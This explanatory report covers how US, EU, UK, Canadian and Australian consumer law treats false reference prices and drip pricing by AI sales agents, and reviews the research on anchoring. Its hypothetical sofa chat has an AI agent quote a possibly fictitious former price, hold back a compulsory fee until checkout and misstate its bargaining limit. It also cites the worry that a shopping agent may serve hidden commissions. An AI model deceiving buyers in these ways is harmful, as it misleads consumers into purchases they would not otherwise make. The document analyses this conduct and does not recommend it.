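# Consumer protection law on reference pricing and drip pricing as limits on AI sales agents

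## Background on price claims, consumer law and AI sales agents

Consumer protection law limits how sellers may use prices to influence buyers. Among other things, it restricts comparing a price with a higher one that was never genuine, and withholding a compulsory fee until a lower price has attracted the buyer. These rules developed around shop signs, catalogues and web pages, but businesses now also sell through AI systems that hold a separate conversation with each customer.

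In a hypothetical chat, a shopper on a furniture retailer's website asks the site's AI agent about a sofa, and the agent says it "was £1,000, now £700". The shopper decides to buy. At the last step, the agent adds a £40 handling fee that applies to every order. The shopper asks for a better deal, and the agent says it cannot go lower.

Each of these statements raises a different legal question. The first is whether the retailer really sold the sofa at £1,000, or offered it at that price, as the word "was" implies. The second is whether the retailer could lawfully quote £700 when nobody could buy the sofa for that amount. The refusal is harder to classify, because if the retailer has authorised the agent to accept £620, the law has to decide whether "cannot go lower" is a false statement about the price or an ordinary bargaining move that buyers know not to take at face value.

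The £1,000 in the chat is a *reference price*, a higher price that a seller puts beside the asking price for comparison. It may be a former price, as here, a list price or a competitor's price. It is a *false reference price* if it was not genuine in the sense the claim implies. *Drip pricing* means showing an initial price that leaves out mandatory charges and adding them later in the purchase. The *total price* includes every charge the buyer cannot avoid, so for the sofa it is £740.

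An *AI sales agent* is an AI system that a business uses to quote prices to buyers, recommend products, bargain or close sales. A *buyer's agent* searches, bargains or buys on a consumer's behalf.

### What sales agents do today

Businesses still give these agents mostly narrow work. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, found in March 2026 that businesses were using agents to handle customer service requests, process refunds and coordinate transactions. Shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions once the user had confirmed them. The agents had limited authority over consumers' affairs and often passed cases to a human.

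Retailers have since made agents available to many more shoppers. Amazon now lets some US customers reach its Alexa for Shopping agent by text message, as James reported in *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (2026). In November 2026, two e-commerce companies, BigCommerce and Firmly, launched agents that any merchant can run on its own site, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). Merchants have a defensive reason to want their own agents, because 86% expect outside AI agents to divert traffic from their websites.

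Retailers also have a commercial reason to pay for sales agents. PYMNTS reports that Walmart shoppers who use the chain's agent, Sparky, spend 40% more per order, and that customers who use Mylow, the agent of the American home-improvement chain Lowe's, are three times more likely to buy. These numbers compare people who chose to use the agent with people who did not. Someone who opens a chat about kitchen taps may well have already planned to buy one, so the figures don't show how much of the difference the agent caused.

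Retailers have responded differently to AI agents that shop for customers. Meta launched its agent Muse on September 8, 2026, and Amazon began blocking it 12 days later, according to International Business Times's *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). In October Walmart announced that it would allow outside agents, each with its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit that the customer sets. Neither retailer has yet shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay. In Britain, Tesco, Marks & Spencer, John Lewis and JD Sports have signed up as launch partners for OpenAI's personal assistant Dots, according to Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026).

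It is not always clear whether an agent serves the buyer or the seller. The CMA warns that a consumer's own agent may not be a "faithful servant", because hidden incentives can bias its recommendations. An assistant presented as a buyer's agent may in effect be a sales agent if it takes commission from the shops it searches.

### Deception and unfairness in US law

The central US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in Title 15 of the US Code. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent them. A practice is unlawful if it is either unfair or deceptive.

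Congress did not define deception. The FTC drew its definition from decided cases in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), and most federal appeals courts have since adopted it. There are three elements:

1. a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer;
2. the consumer's reading of it is reasonable in the circumstances;
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

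The first element requires only that a practice be likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. The FTC considers the whole course of dealing, and a late correction may not be enough to avoid liability. If the seller secured the first contact through deception, it may have broken the law even if the buyer learned the truth before paying.

The second element protects sellers from unreasonable readings of their claims. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio does not deceive them by using the name. The FTC takes this example from one of its 1963 decisions. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would react.

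The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it has also treated information about cost as material. A false "was £1,000" claim would therefore meet the third element, materiality, unless the seller could produce evidence that buyers did not care about it.

A practice can be unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act even if it creates no false belief. Congress added the test for unfairness to the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) applies this test to prices that a business sets for one consumer using data about that consumer. In one example, a hotel charges a guest more because personal data suggest that the guest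 is traveling to a funeral. The higher price may be the substantial injury. A guest who does not know that the price is personalized has no reason to look elsewhere, and the hotel could achieve any benefits of such pricing without hiding it. The FTC offers the example for discussion and takes no position on whether the same price would be unfair if the hotel disclosed everything.

### Misleading and aggressive practices in EU and UK law

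The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets one framework for all member states, and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would add to it. Britain implemented the Directive in 2008 and kept most of its substance after leaving the EU. The current British law is the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (DMCC Act), whose rules on unfair trading apply to conduct from 6 April 2025. The Directive and the DMCC Act share three main categories of unfair practice.

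A *misleading action* gives the consumer false information, or presents information in a way likely to deceive. Under the Directive's chapter on *Unfair Commercial Practices*, a trader can mislead through overall presentation even when every fact is correct.

A *misleading omission* leaves out information that a consumer needs for an informed decision. Supplying it late, unclearly or where the consumer is unlikely to see it counts as leaving it out. Under the DMCC Act, a court must consider the medium's limits of space or time, and what the trader did to overcome them.

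An *aggressive practice* uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. The most relevant to a chat is undue influence, which means using a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed choice. The timing of the pressure and any vulnerability the trader exploits both matter. American law has no separate category for aggressive practices. They would most naturally be treated as unfair practices, which requires showing substantial injury.

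Both laws also require *professional diligence*, the care that honest practice in the trade would lead a consumer to expect.

These tests all use the *average consumer*, a hypothetical buyer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group. The same applies to an especially vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. Vulnerability can come from age, health, credulity or circumstances. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), gives the example of training courses advertised to people who have just lost their jobs. Under the DMCC Act, the average consumer is taken not to know what the trader has concealed, even if the facts were available elsewhere.

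The question is then whether the practice is likely to make the consumer take a *transactional decision* that they would not otherwise have taken. Under the CMA's guidance, the term covers not only purchases but also visiting a shop or clicking through on a website. A price can therefore matter even if it only gets the shopper to the next screen, regardless of what the shopper learns there.

### Per se rules and standards

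The tests described so far are standards. Under a standard, a practice is unlawful only if it is likely to affect someone's decision, and somebody has to judge whether it is. A *per se rule* makes a practice unlawful without proof that it affected, or would affect, anyone's decision.

Under the DMCC Act, misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and lapses of professional diligence are unfair only if they are likely to change the average consumer's decision. Two other groups of practices are unfair regardless of their likely effect on that decision. The first is a list of 32 banned practices in a schedule to the Act, including fake reviews. The second is omitting required information, such as the total price, from an *invitation to purchase*, which is a communication that tells a consumer enough about a product and its price to decide whether to buy it.

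In the sofa example, a regulator that challenges the £700 quote under the rule on invitations to purchase has to establish two facts about the offer, namely that it was an invitation to purchase and that it left out a charge every buyer must pay. A regulator that challenges "was £1,000" as a misleading action must show that the claim was false or deceptive. It must then persuade a court that the claim was likely to change the average consumer's decision, which is a judgement about a hypothetical person.

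The Directive makes this judgement less demanding by describing the average consumer test as "not a statistical test" and leaving national courts to use their own sense of how a typical buyer would react. The CMA likewise treats the average consumer as notional and requires no evidence that real consumers were affected. In the United States, the FTC's presumptions about express claims and cost also make deception easier to establish, and bring the standard close to a per se rule where a seller states a false price outright.

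EU legislators drew up a list of banned practices to give traders greater legal certainty, and a trader can check an offer against it. But the list covers only practices its drafters thought of. A general standard can cover sales techniques that nobody had seen when the law was passed, though it leaves honest sellers less sure what is legal. This trade-off is sharper for an AI agent than for a human salesperson, because software can compare a quoted price with a table of compulsory fees on every sale but can only estimate how a court would judge a sales phrase.

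### Who enforces the rules

In the United States, the FTC can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order a business to stop, and the business can appeal to a federal court. Under Section 5, the FTC can seek civil penalties only for breaches of a final FTC order, knowing breaches of an FTC rule, and conduct that a business knows the FTC has already condemned in a contested case. A seller that breaches only Section 5's general terms faces no civil penalty, which is one reason the FTC writes specific rules, such as its rule on fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. State authorities often join FTC cases. For example, the landlord Greystar agreed in December 2025 to pay $24 million after the FTC and Colorado sued over its rent advertising. Individual buyers cannot sue under Section 5, so they rely on state consumer laws.

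In the EU, member states are responsible for enforcement. The Directive requires them to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and to let people and organisations with a legitimate interest start proceedings before a court or an authority. It also endorses letting courts and authorities require traders to produce evidence for their factual claims. This is a considerable power when the claim is about a former price, because the trader holds the sales records. A 2019 amendment also requires member states to give harmed consumers remedies that include compensation.

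Local trading standards offices, the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, and the CMA enforce consumer law in the UK. Since April 2025, the CMA has had direct enforcement powers, which let it decide for itself that a trader has broken the law (*Consumer protection enforcement guidance*). It applies the same law to AI systems as to staff and has published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. Many breaches are also crimes, punishable by up to two years in prison.

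Private buyers in Britain cannot yet use the DMCC Act's new rights to cancel a purchase, claim a discount or recover damages, because the main sections are not in force. For now, according to Business Companion, a guide to trading standards law, consumers still depend on the 2008 regulations. As drafted, the new rights cover misleading actions and aggressive practices but not omissions. A shopper who saw the £40 fee only at the last step would therefore have to argue that the £700 quote was itself a misleading action.

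## How a first number changes what people will pay

A shopper who sees a sofa marked "was £1,000, now £700" may become more willing to pay £700 for several reasons. One is *anchoring*, the tendency of a number seen first to shift later judgments of value towards it, even when the number carries no information. Suppose the shopper would have valued the sofa at £650, but values it at £720 after seeing £1,000. The increase is due to anchoring if seeing £1,000 on a raffle ticket would have caused the same increase.

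The shopper may instead have learned something about the sofa's value. If the retailer really did sell it at £1,000, other customers thought it was worth that much, and rival shops may charge a similar amount. These are sensible reasons to value the sofa more highly, and the shopper is mistaken only if the retailer's claim about the earlier price is false.

Some people also enjoy a bargain for its own sake. The economist Richard Thaler named this pleasure *transaction utility* in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), and separated it from what the buyer gains by having the goods at that price. In a simplified version, a person buys when

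(v − p) + t(r − p) > 0

Here v is what the sofa is worth to the buyer, p is the asking price, r is the reference price, and t is the pleasure the buyer gets from each pound of apparent saving. Suppose a shopper values the sofa at £680 and gets 10p of pleasure from each pound saved. Paying £700 for the sofa would be a £20 loss on the goods alone, but the apparent saving of £300 adds £30 of pleasure, so the shopper buys. Anchoring and learning both raise v, whereas a taste for bargains leaves v at £680 and adds the second term.

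The difference matters to a law about deception because an anchored shopper may not believe anything false. A shopper who learned from a false £1,000 price has a false belief about the market, and a bargain hunter has a false belief about the saving.

### Anchoring in estimates

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

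People can also anchor on a number they calculate themselves. The same paper describes high-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, so those who began with 8 × 7 started from a higher number.

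Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was *insufficient adjustment*. People start at the first number and move towards a sensible answer, but stop too soon. In later versions of this explanation, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. A shopper who thinks such sofas cost between £500 and £800 would settle near £800 if the first number was £1,000, and near £500 if it was £300. The main rival explanation, *selective accessibility*, is that the first number affects which information comes to mind. Wondering whether a sofa could be worth £1,000 makes the shopper think of the hardwood frame and good fabric, and these are still in mind when the shopper decides on a figure.

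Neither explanation has held up well. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four studies with 898 participants, and found no effect of time in any. Time pressure is hard to create, though. In the first study, people with a time limit finished in less than half the time of those without one, but did not report feeling more hurried. Röseler and colleagues also consider selective accessibility already falsified by earlier experiments. Psychologists are much better at producing anchoring than at explaining it, and they have no settled theory that predicts which sales phrases will anchor a buyer.

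Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents tour a house in Tucson, Arizona, that had been officially appraised at $135,000. Each agent had 20 minutes and a 10-page packet that included recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price.

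| Listing price shown | Reasonable purchase price (mean) | Lowest offer the agent would accept as seller (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $111,454 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $123,209 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $124,653 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $127,318 | $123,818 |

Adding $30,000 to the listing price raised what the agents thought reasonable to pay by nearly $16,000, and most of that increase came from the first $10,000 added. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations.

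But a listing price, unlike a number from a spun wheel, comes from a seller who knows the house. An agent could reasonably treat it as evidence of value, and the experiment cannot separate that from anchoring. Later results with property professionals vary. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents, where 0% means the anchor had no effect and 100% means estimates moved one for one with it. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) gave some appraisers an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. The difference was in the direction that anchoring predicts but was not statistically significant.

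### From estimates to willingness to pay

Sellers care more about what buyers will pay than about their estimates, which cost buyers nothing to give. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

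The students could end up spending real money based on their answers. If the second answer counted, the researchers drew a price at random, and the student bought at that price if it was no higher than their stated maximum. The stated maximum affected whether they bought but not the price, so they had no reason to overstate or understate it.

Students whose social security digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the class valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not what either was worth in dollars.

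*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the exercise with 78 students in Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $28 for a keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $31. The correlation between the number and willingness to pay was close to zero for all six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. In a companion experiment, students stated the lowest price they would accept as sellers, and the anchoring effects were very weak.

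A second result from the original paper is also in doubt. Ariely and colleagues offered people money to listen to an unpleasant noise. People first asked about a payment of 50 cents then demanded about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013) could not reproduce this result in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. They also showed that a striking first result deserves caution because the risk of a false positive depends on the study's statistical power and the number of researchers exploring the question, as well as on the significance level.

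In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, however, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found that anchors clearly affected willingness to pay in both classrooms and laboratories, whether the anchors were social security digits or random numbers. They also found no statistical sign that selective publication had produced the earlier positive results.

*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) offers a way to reconcile these findings, which is that a first number may affect valuations when people think it is informative. In its experiment, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a gap that chance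 could easily explain. These participants knew their number was meaningless because they had rolled it themselves. Yoon and colleagues had told people that the price was random but had not ruled out a link to the true price. In an older experiment, about a third of participants thought that even their social security number was informative.

Ioannidis and colleagues then pooled 19 studies with real payments. Numbers that were informative, or that participants could have mistaken for informative, changed valuations, with larger effects for unfamiliar goods. Transparently random numbers had no effect, but the evidence for this is limited, since only their own study and the one by Fudenberg and colleagues used such numbers. The result is consistent with a much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effects from across the field. The average effect was 0.825 standard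 deviations, and it stayed large after a correction for publication bias. Effects were smaller or absent when the numbers were random or when participants had money at stake.

### Inflated prices in shops

*Experimental Design*, which reports a set of laboratory experiments, compares its anchoring question to a supermarket label on a £6.95 product that gives its normal price as £9.95. Retailers present the higher number as a fact about the product, not as the result of a die roll. The evidence that Ioannidis and colleagues assembled suggests that numbers of this sort move valuations, and that a false one can move them as far as a true one if the shopper cannot tell the difference. The failed replications with random numbers are therefore little reassurance about false discounts.

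A number can influence people's estimates even when they don't believe it. George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and found that absurd anchors like this worked as well as plausible ones. *Anchoring and Adjustment* also describes their work. Anchors have less effect when people are deciding what to pay. According to Yoon and colleagues, they affect willingness to pay more when they fall within the range of what people would ordinarily offer.

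Joel Urbany, William Bearden and Dan Weilbaker tested advertised discounts in a computer shopping simulation, reported in *The Effect of Plausible and Exaggerated Reference Prices on Consumer Perceptions and Price Search* (1988). An exaggerated reference price still made the offer look like better value, even though participants were more sceptical of it, so a seller can gain from a claim that buyers do not fully believe.

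Field studies have found similar effects. Donald Ngwe's *Fake Discounts Drive Real Revenues in Retail* found that higher list prices increased purchases at a fashion company's outlet stores, even when the company had never sold the goods at those prices. Shoppers may have taken the list price as a sign of quality or liked the apparent saving, and sales records alone cannot show which. When customers choose what to pay, suggested amounts have a milder effect. A review by Ioannidis and colleagues includes field experiments with more than 19,000 people, in which payments averaged about 13% more with high suggestions than with low ones.

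### When a comparison price helps the buyer

One reason for economists to defend true reference prices is that they can help buyers judge quality. In *Discount Pricing* (2020), Mark Armstrong and Yongmin Chen show how later buyers can infer from a high initial price that the seller chose to supply a good product.

Leaving aside the £40 handling fee, suppose the sofa is worth £900 to a shopper if it is well made and £400 if it is not, and the shopper thinks both equally likely. The expected value is £650, so the shopper refuses to pay £700. A genuine former price of £1,000 raises the chance that the sofa is well made to 80%. The expected value is now £800, so the shopper buys and is £100 better off on average. If the £1,000 is invented and the true chance is still 50%, a shopper who believes it pays £700 for a sofa worth £650 on average.

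A reference price can also save a buyer the trouble of looking elsewhere. Suppose that checking another shop costs £20 in time, and the other shop may have the sofa for £600, a saving of £100. The trip is worthwhile only if the chance of finding the lower price is above 20%, so a shopper who puts it at 40% will go. If a truthful comparison with competitors' prices shows that the chance is really 10%, the shopper stays at home and is £10 better off on average, because the trip would have cost £20 for an expected saving of £10. If the chance really is 40% but a false comparison convinces the shopper that it is 10%, the shopper stays at home and is £20 worse off on average, because the trip would have cost £20 for an expected saving of £40.

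In some models false claims do no direct harm. A shopper who values the sofa at £750 anyway, and who could not have found it cheaper, loses nothing by believing the £1,000 claim. A shopper who ignores all discount claims doesn't overpay because of one either. But false claims can still hurt buyers when nobody believes them. If everyone ignores discount claims, an honest seller has no way to show that the sofa is well made, and the shopper in the quality example refuses a purchase that would have been worth £100.

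Transaction utility makes the harm from a false discount harder to calculate, because an economist must first decide whether to count the buyer's mistaken pleasure. The bargain hunter who values the sofa at £680 pays £20 too much but gets £30 of pleasure from a saving that never existed. If that pleasure counts in full, the lie has left the buyer £10 better off. Few people would accept this as a defence, because the buyer would have refused the deal if they had known the truth, and the pleasure lasts only until they find out.

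### First offers in bargaining

In a negotiation, the first number is usually an opening demand or offer. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, combined studies of simulated negotiations and found that the opening figure significantly affected the deals people reached.

Besides anchoring, an opening offer can give information about the *reservation price* of the person making it, the worst price they would still accept. If a seller opens at £1,000, a buyer may reasonably guess that the seller will not go down to £500. The opening offer also affects the result through arithmetic, because negotiators who make equal concessions will meet halfway between their first offers. If the buyer opens at £500, a seller who opens at £1,000 will end at £750, and one who opens at £900 will end at £700, even if neither opening has changed anyone's view of what the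 sofa is worth.

Real sales suggest that the effect can be small when buyers have other sources of information. Across more than 14,000 home sales, higher starting prices were associated with higher selling prices, but overpricing an average home by 10% to 20% added only $117 to $163 to the final price. In the Tucson experiment, a listing price about a quarter higher moved the agents' figures by thousands of dollars. House buyers have weeks to inspect the property, consult an agent and walk away. A shopper in a ten-minute chat has fewer of these protections, but the effect there may still be smaller than in the laboratory.

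### Average effects and individual buyers

Regulators can often rely on evidence that inflated reference prices change typical behaviour, because the American, EU and UK tests all depend on how consumers are likely to react. This evidence is much weaker for showing what happened to one customer. Nobody can observe what the same shopper would have paid without seeing the £1,000, so the experiments compare groups instead.

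Even a large average difference leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen person who saw the high number would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the die-rolling experiment with wine, the figure is about 52%.

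Testing the individual buyer afterwards would not help much either. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined 41 studies that had measured the same people on several anchoring tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was about 0.13, so someone who stays close to the anchor on one question may well ignore it on the next. If a buyer sought compensation for a false "was £1,000", neither the buyer nor the retailer could prove much with the buyer's result on an anchoring test.

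## When a former or list price counts as false

Because the effect on one shopper is hard to prove, courts and regulators concentrate on whether the comparison was true. That depends on which price the seller used as the reference. "Was £1,000" is a claim about the retailer's own past prices, while "£1,000 elsewhere" is a claim about other shops' prices, so evidence for one may be useless for the other.

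### What each comparison claims

The FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explain the main kinds of reference price using the example of a fictional shopkeeper, John Doe, who sells fountain pens. The Guides explain to advertisers how the FTC interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act and carry no penalties of their own.

When a seller advertises its own former price, it must have genuinely offered the goods at that price. Suppose a retailer normally charges $7.50 for a pen, raises the price to $10 for a few days knowing that almost nobody will buy, and then advertises "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" The bargain is false, even though the pens did briefly cost $10, because $7.50 was the regular price. The word "Sale" alone implies a reduction worth having, so using it for a cut from $10 to $9.99 would mislead customers.

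A competitor's price used for comparison must be the going rate where the seller trades. If several of the main local shops charge $10 for a pen, a seller may advertise "Price Elsewhere $10, Our Price $7.50". If only a few small suburban shops charge $15, the seller may not advertise "Retail Value $15.00", because customers would take $15 to be the prevailing price.

A "compare at" or comparable-value claim refers to different goods of similar quality. To make such a claim, Doe must make clear that the comparison is with another pen. That pen must be essentially similar to the one Doe is selling, and a reasonable number of the principal local shops must charge the price Doe quotes for it.

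Manufacturers issue list prices and recommended retail prices, and many shoppers assume that shops generally charge them. A retailer may advertise a reduction from a list price if shops in the area make substantial sales at that price. The FTC expects a local retailer to check this, but lets a national manufacturer rely on an honest estimate, such as one from a market survey. Under the *Guidelines regarding price indications and comparisons* from the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, a retailer must be able to show that other retailers actually charge the recommended price.

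In conversation, an AI sales agent can easily slip from a claim about the retailer's former price to one about the general market price while quoting the same number. The retailer can check the claim that a sofa "was £1,000" against its own price log, but the log is little help in proving that it is "a £1,000 sofa", which a shopper may reasonably take to mean that such sofas generally cost £1,000.

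### Why fair value is no defence

Under American law, a seller who invented the £1,000 cannot defend it by arguing that the sofa is worth the £700 the buyer paid. The US Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965) that misrepresenting any fact is deceptive if it materially induces someone to buy. Colgate's television commercials had appeared to show its shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the sandpaper was actually plexiglass with sand on it. The Court said it did not matter whether the cream could soften real sandpaper, just as falsely claiming that a product ordinarily sells for more had long counted as deception even when buyers got their money's worth.

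Even if the sofa is worth £700, the false saving may still have stopped the buyer from looking at other sofas or from waiting until the old one wore out.

In 1965 the US Supreme Court upheld an FTC finding against the Mary Carter Paint Company, which advertised a free can of paint with every can bought. The company had no history of selling single cans. It had put the price of two cans on one, so the "regular" price of a single can was fictitious.

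A false discount can be unlawful without entitling the buyer to any money, because fair value matters more when buyers sue for compensation. *One Strike And You're Out* (Oliver, 2026) explains that damages in California are the difference between what the customer paid and what the product was worth. A buyer who paid £700 for a sofa worth £700 would get no damages, which helps explain why plaintiffs often add a claim for a full refund under a second statute. New Jersey courts have held that buyers who received what they purchased had no measurable loss, even if the reference price was inaccurate.

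### One price history under seven sets of rules

Suppose a retailer launched the sofa 180 days ago and has since changed its price twice. The amounts have no currency because several countries' rules will be applied to the same price history.

| Days since launch | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 101 to 160 | 700 | 40 |
| 161 to 180 | 1,000 | 2 |

On day 181, the retailer advertises the sofa as "was 1,000, now 700". It charged 1,000 the day before and for two-thirds of the time the sofa has been for sale, but four in five buyers paid 700.

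| Rules | Most important figures | Is the claim acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Guides | 120 of 180 days at 1,000, but only the last 20 in a row | Arguable |
| California | 30 of the last 90 days at 1,000 | Probably not |
| New Jersey | 30 of the last 90 days at 1,000 | Yes |
| EU | Lowest price in the last 30 days was 700 | No |
| Canada | 20% of sales but 67% of days at 1,000 | Yes, if the price was in good faith |
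| UK | 20 days and 2 sales at 1,000 since the last promotion | Arguable, probably not |
| Australia | 20 days at 1,000 immediately before the sale | Probably not |

### The American tests

Under the Guides, a retailer must have offered the product at the former price openly and actively, in good faith, for a "reasonably substantial period of time" in the recent, regular course of business. It need not have sold any at that price. But if the advertisement says "formerly sold at", the retailer must have made substantial sales at that price, and ten sales out of 50 would be weak support for that claim.

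The retailer can point to the 100 days at 1,000 when the sofa was new. The FTC could answer that this period ended 80 days ago, and that what followed looks much like Doe's pricing of his pens, where he briefly raised a popular price and then returned to it. The Guides don't specify a number of days, so the outcome may depend on why the retailer last raised the price. The 1,000 is fictitious if the retailer raised the price in order to advertise a cut, but the claim is defensible if one promotion had ended and the retailer honestly hoped to sell at full price again.

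California's rule is more exact. Section 17501 of its Business and Professions Code forbids advertising a former price unless it was the *prevailing market price* within the three months before the advertisement, or the seller clearly states when it applied. According to National Law Review's *How to Comply With FTC and California Strike-Through Pricing Laws* (2026), the prevailing price is the common or predominant price across the market, not just at the retailer's own shop.

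If no other shop stocks the sofa, its predominant price over those three months was 700, whether the court counts days or sales. The retailer could argue that 1,000 prevailed at some point within the three months, and that this is enough. If other shops had all been charging 1,000 throughout, the retailer could also argue that their sales made 1,000 the prevailing price, even though it was charging 700 itself.

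Adding a date would not necessarily stop the claim from being misleading. "Was 1,000 until yesterday" is accurate, but a shopper who reads it would not learn that the item was priced at 700 for 60 days.

In New Jersey, as Oliver describes the rule, the retailer must have offered the product at the former price for at least 28 of the preceding 90 days. The sofa was priced at 1,000 for 30 of those days (days 91 to 100 and 161 to 180), so the claim meets the New Jersey rule, although it probably fails in California.

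### Thirty days in the European Union

In 2019 the EU amended its Price Indication Directive so that any trader who announces a price reduction must state the *prior price* (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Amendments to Directive 98/6/EC*). The prior price is the lowest price the trader applied during a period of at least 30 days before the reduction.

For the sofa, the 30 days run from day 151 to day 180. The price was still 700 for the first ten days, so the prior price is 700 and there is no reduction to announce. The retailer's motives and the number of sofas it sold do not matter.

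Some traders had complied by printing the 30-day low in small type while measuring the discount from a higher price. The discount supermarket Aldi Süd did this in its German brochures, advertising one product as reduced from €1.69, its last selling price, to €1.29, which was also its 30-day low. In *Aldi Süd* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that traders must calculate the advertised reduction from the 30-day low. The ruling covers both percentages and promotional phrases that stress how good a price is, such as Aldi's "price highlight".

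The rule applies to price reductions, which leaves open how to treat recommended prices and other comparisons. EuroCommerce (2024), which represents retailers, wants the EU to expressly allow such comparisons and give clear criteria for when they are fair. According to GALA's *New guidelines for price indications and comparisons*, however, the Dutch regulator does not let retailers cross out a recommended price or calculate a percentage discount from one. The Landgericht Heilbronn (2026), a German regional court, ordered a food retailer to stop advertising "-56%" beside a crossed-out recommended price of 89 cents, because the percentage was not based on the retailer's own lowest price in the previous 30 days.

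National rules make some exceptions. Member states may treat perishable food differently, since shops have to sell it before it spoils. In the Netherlands, a shop that cuts a price in stages may keep showing the original price for up to three months, as long as the price only goes down. For a new product, the shop may choose a reasonable shorter period and state what it is.

### Canada's alternative tests

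Canada's Competition Act lets a seller justify a former price by meeting either a volume test or a time test. Under the volume test, the seller must have sold a substantial volume of the product at that price or higher within a reasonable period before or after the claim. Under the time test, the seller must have offered the product at that price or higher, in good faith, for a substantial period recently before or immediately after the claim.

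The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, generally treats more than half of sales over 12 months as a substantial volume, and more than half of a six-month period as a substantial period. It may use shorter periods for some products, such as seasonal goods.

The sofa fails the volume test, with only ten of 50 sales at 1,000, but passes the time test, with 120 of about 180 days at that price. Even if the Bureau disregarded the last 20 days as a setup for the sale, the first 100 would still be 56% of the period. The retailer would have more difficulty showing good faith. Eight sales in 100 days is slow, and the Bureau could ask whether the retailer ever expected customers to pay 1,000.

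The two tests suit different honest sellers. A furniture shop that displays an expensive sofa for months but sells few of them can rely on the time test, while a shop with frequent promotions can rely on the volume test if most customers still pay full price.

### General standards in the UK and Australia

The UK sets no fixed period for a "was" price, so the price has to pass the DMCC Act's general test for misleading actions. In its 2016 guidance for traders, the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a professional body, listed questions for retailers to consider, including how long the higher price lasted compared with the sale, how recently it applied and whether the shop made significant sales at it. The sofa's higher price is recent, but it lasted only 20 days and produced two sales. The comparison would look even worse if the retailer ran the sale for two months. An enforcer would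 have a good case but could still lose.

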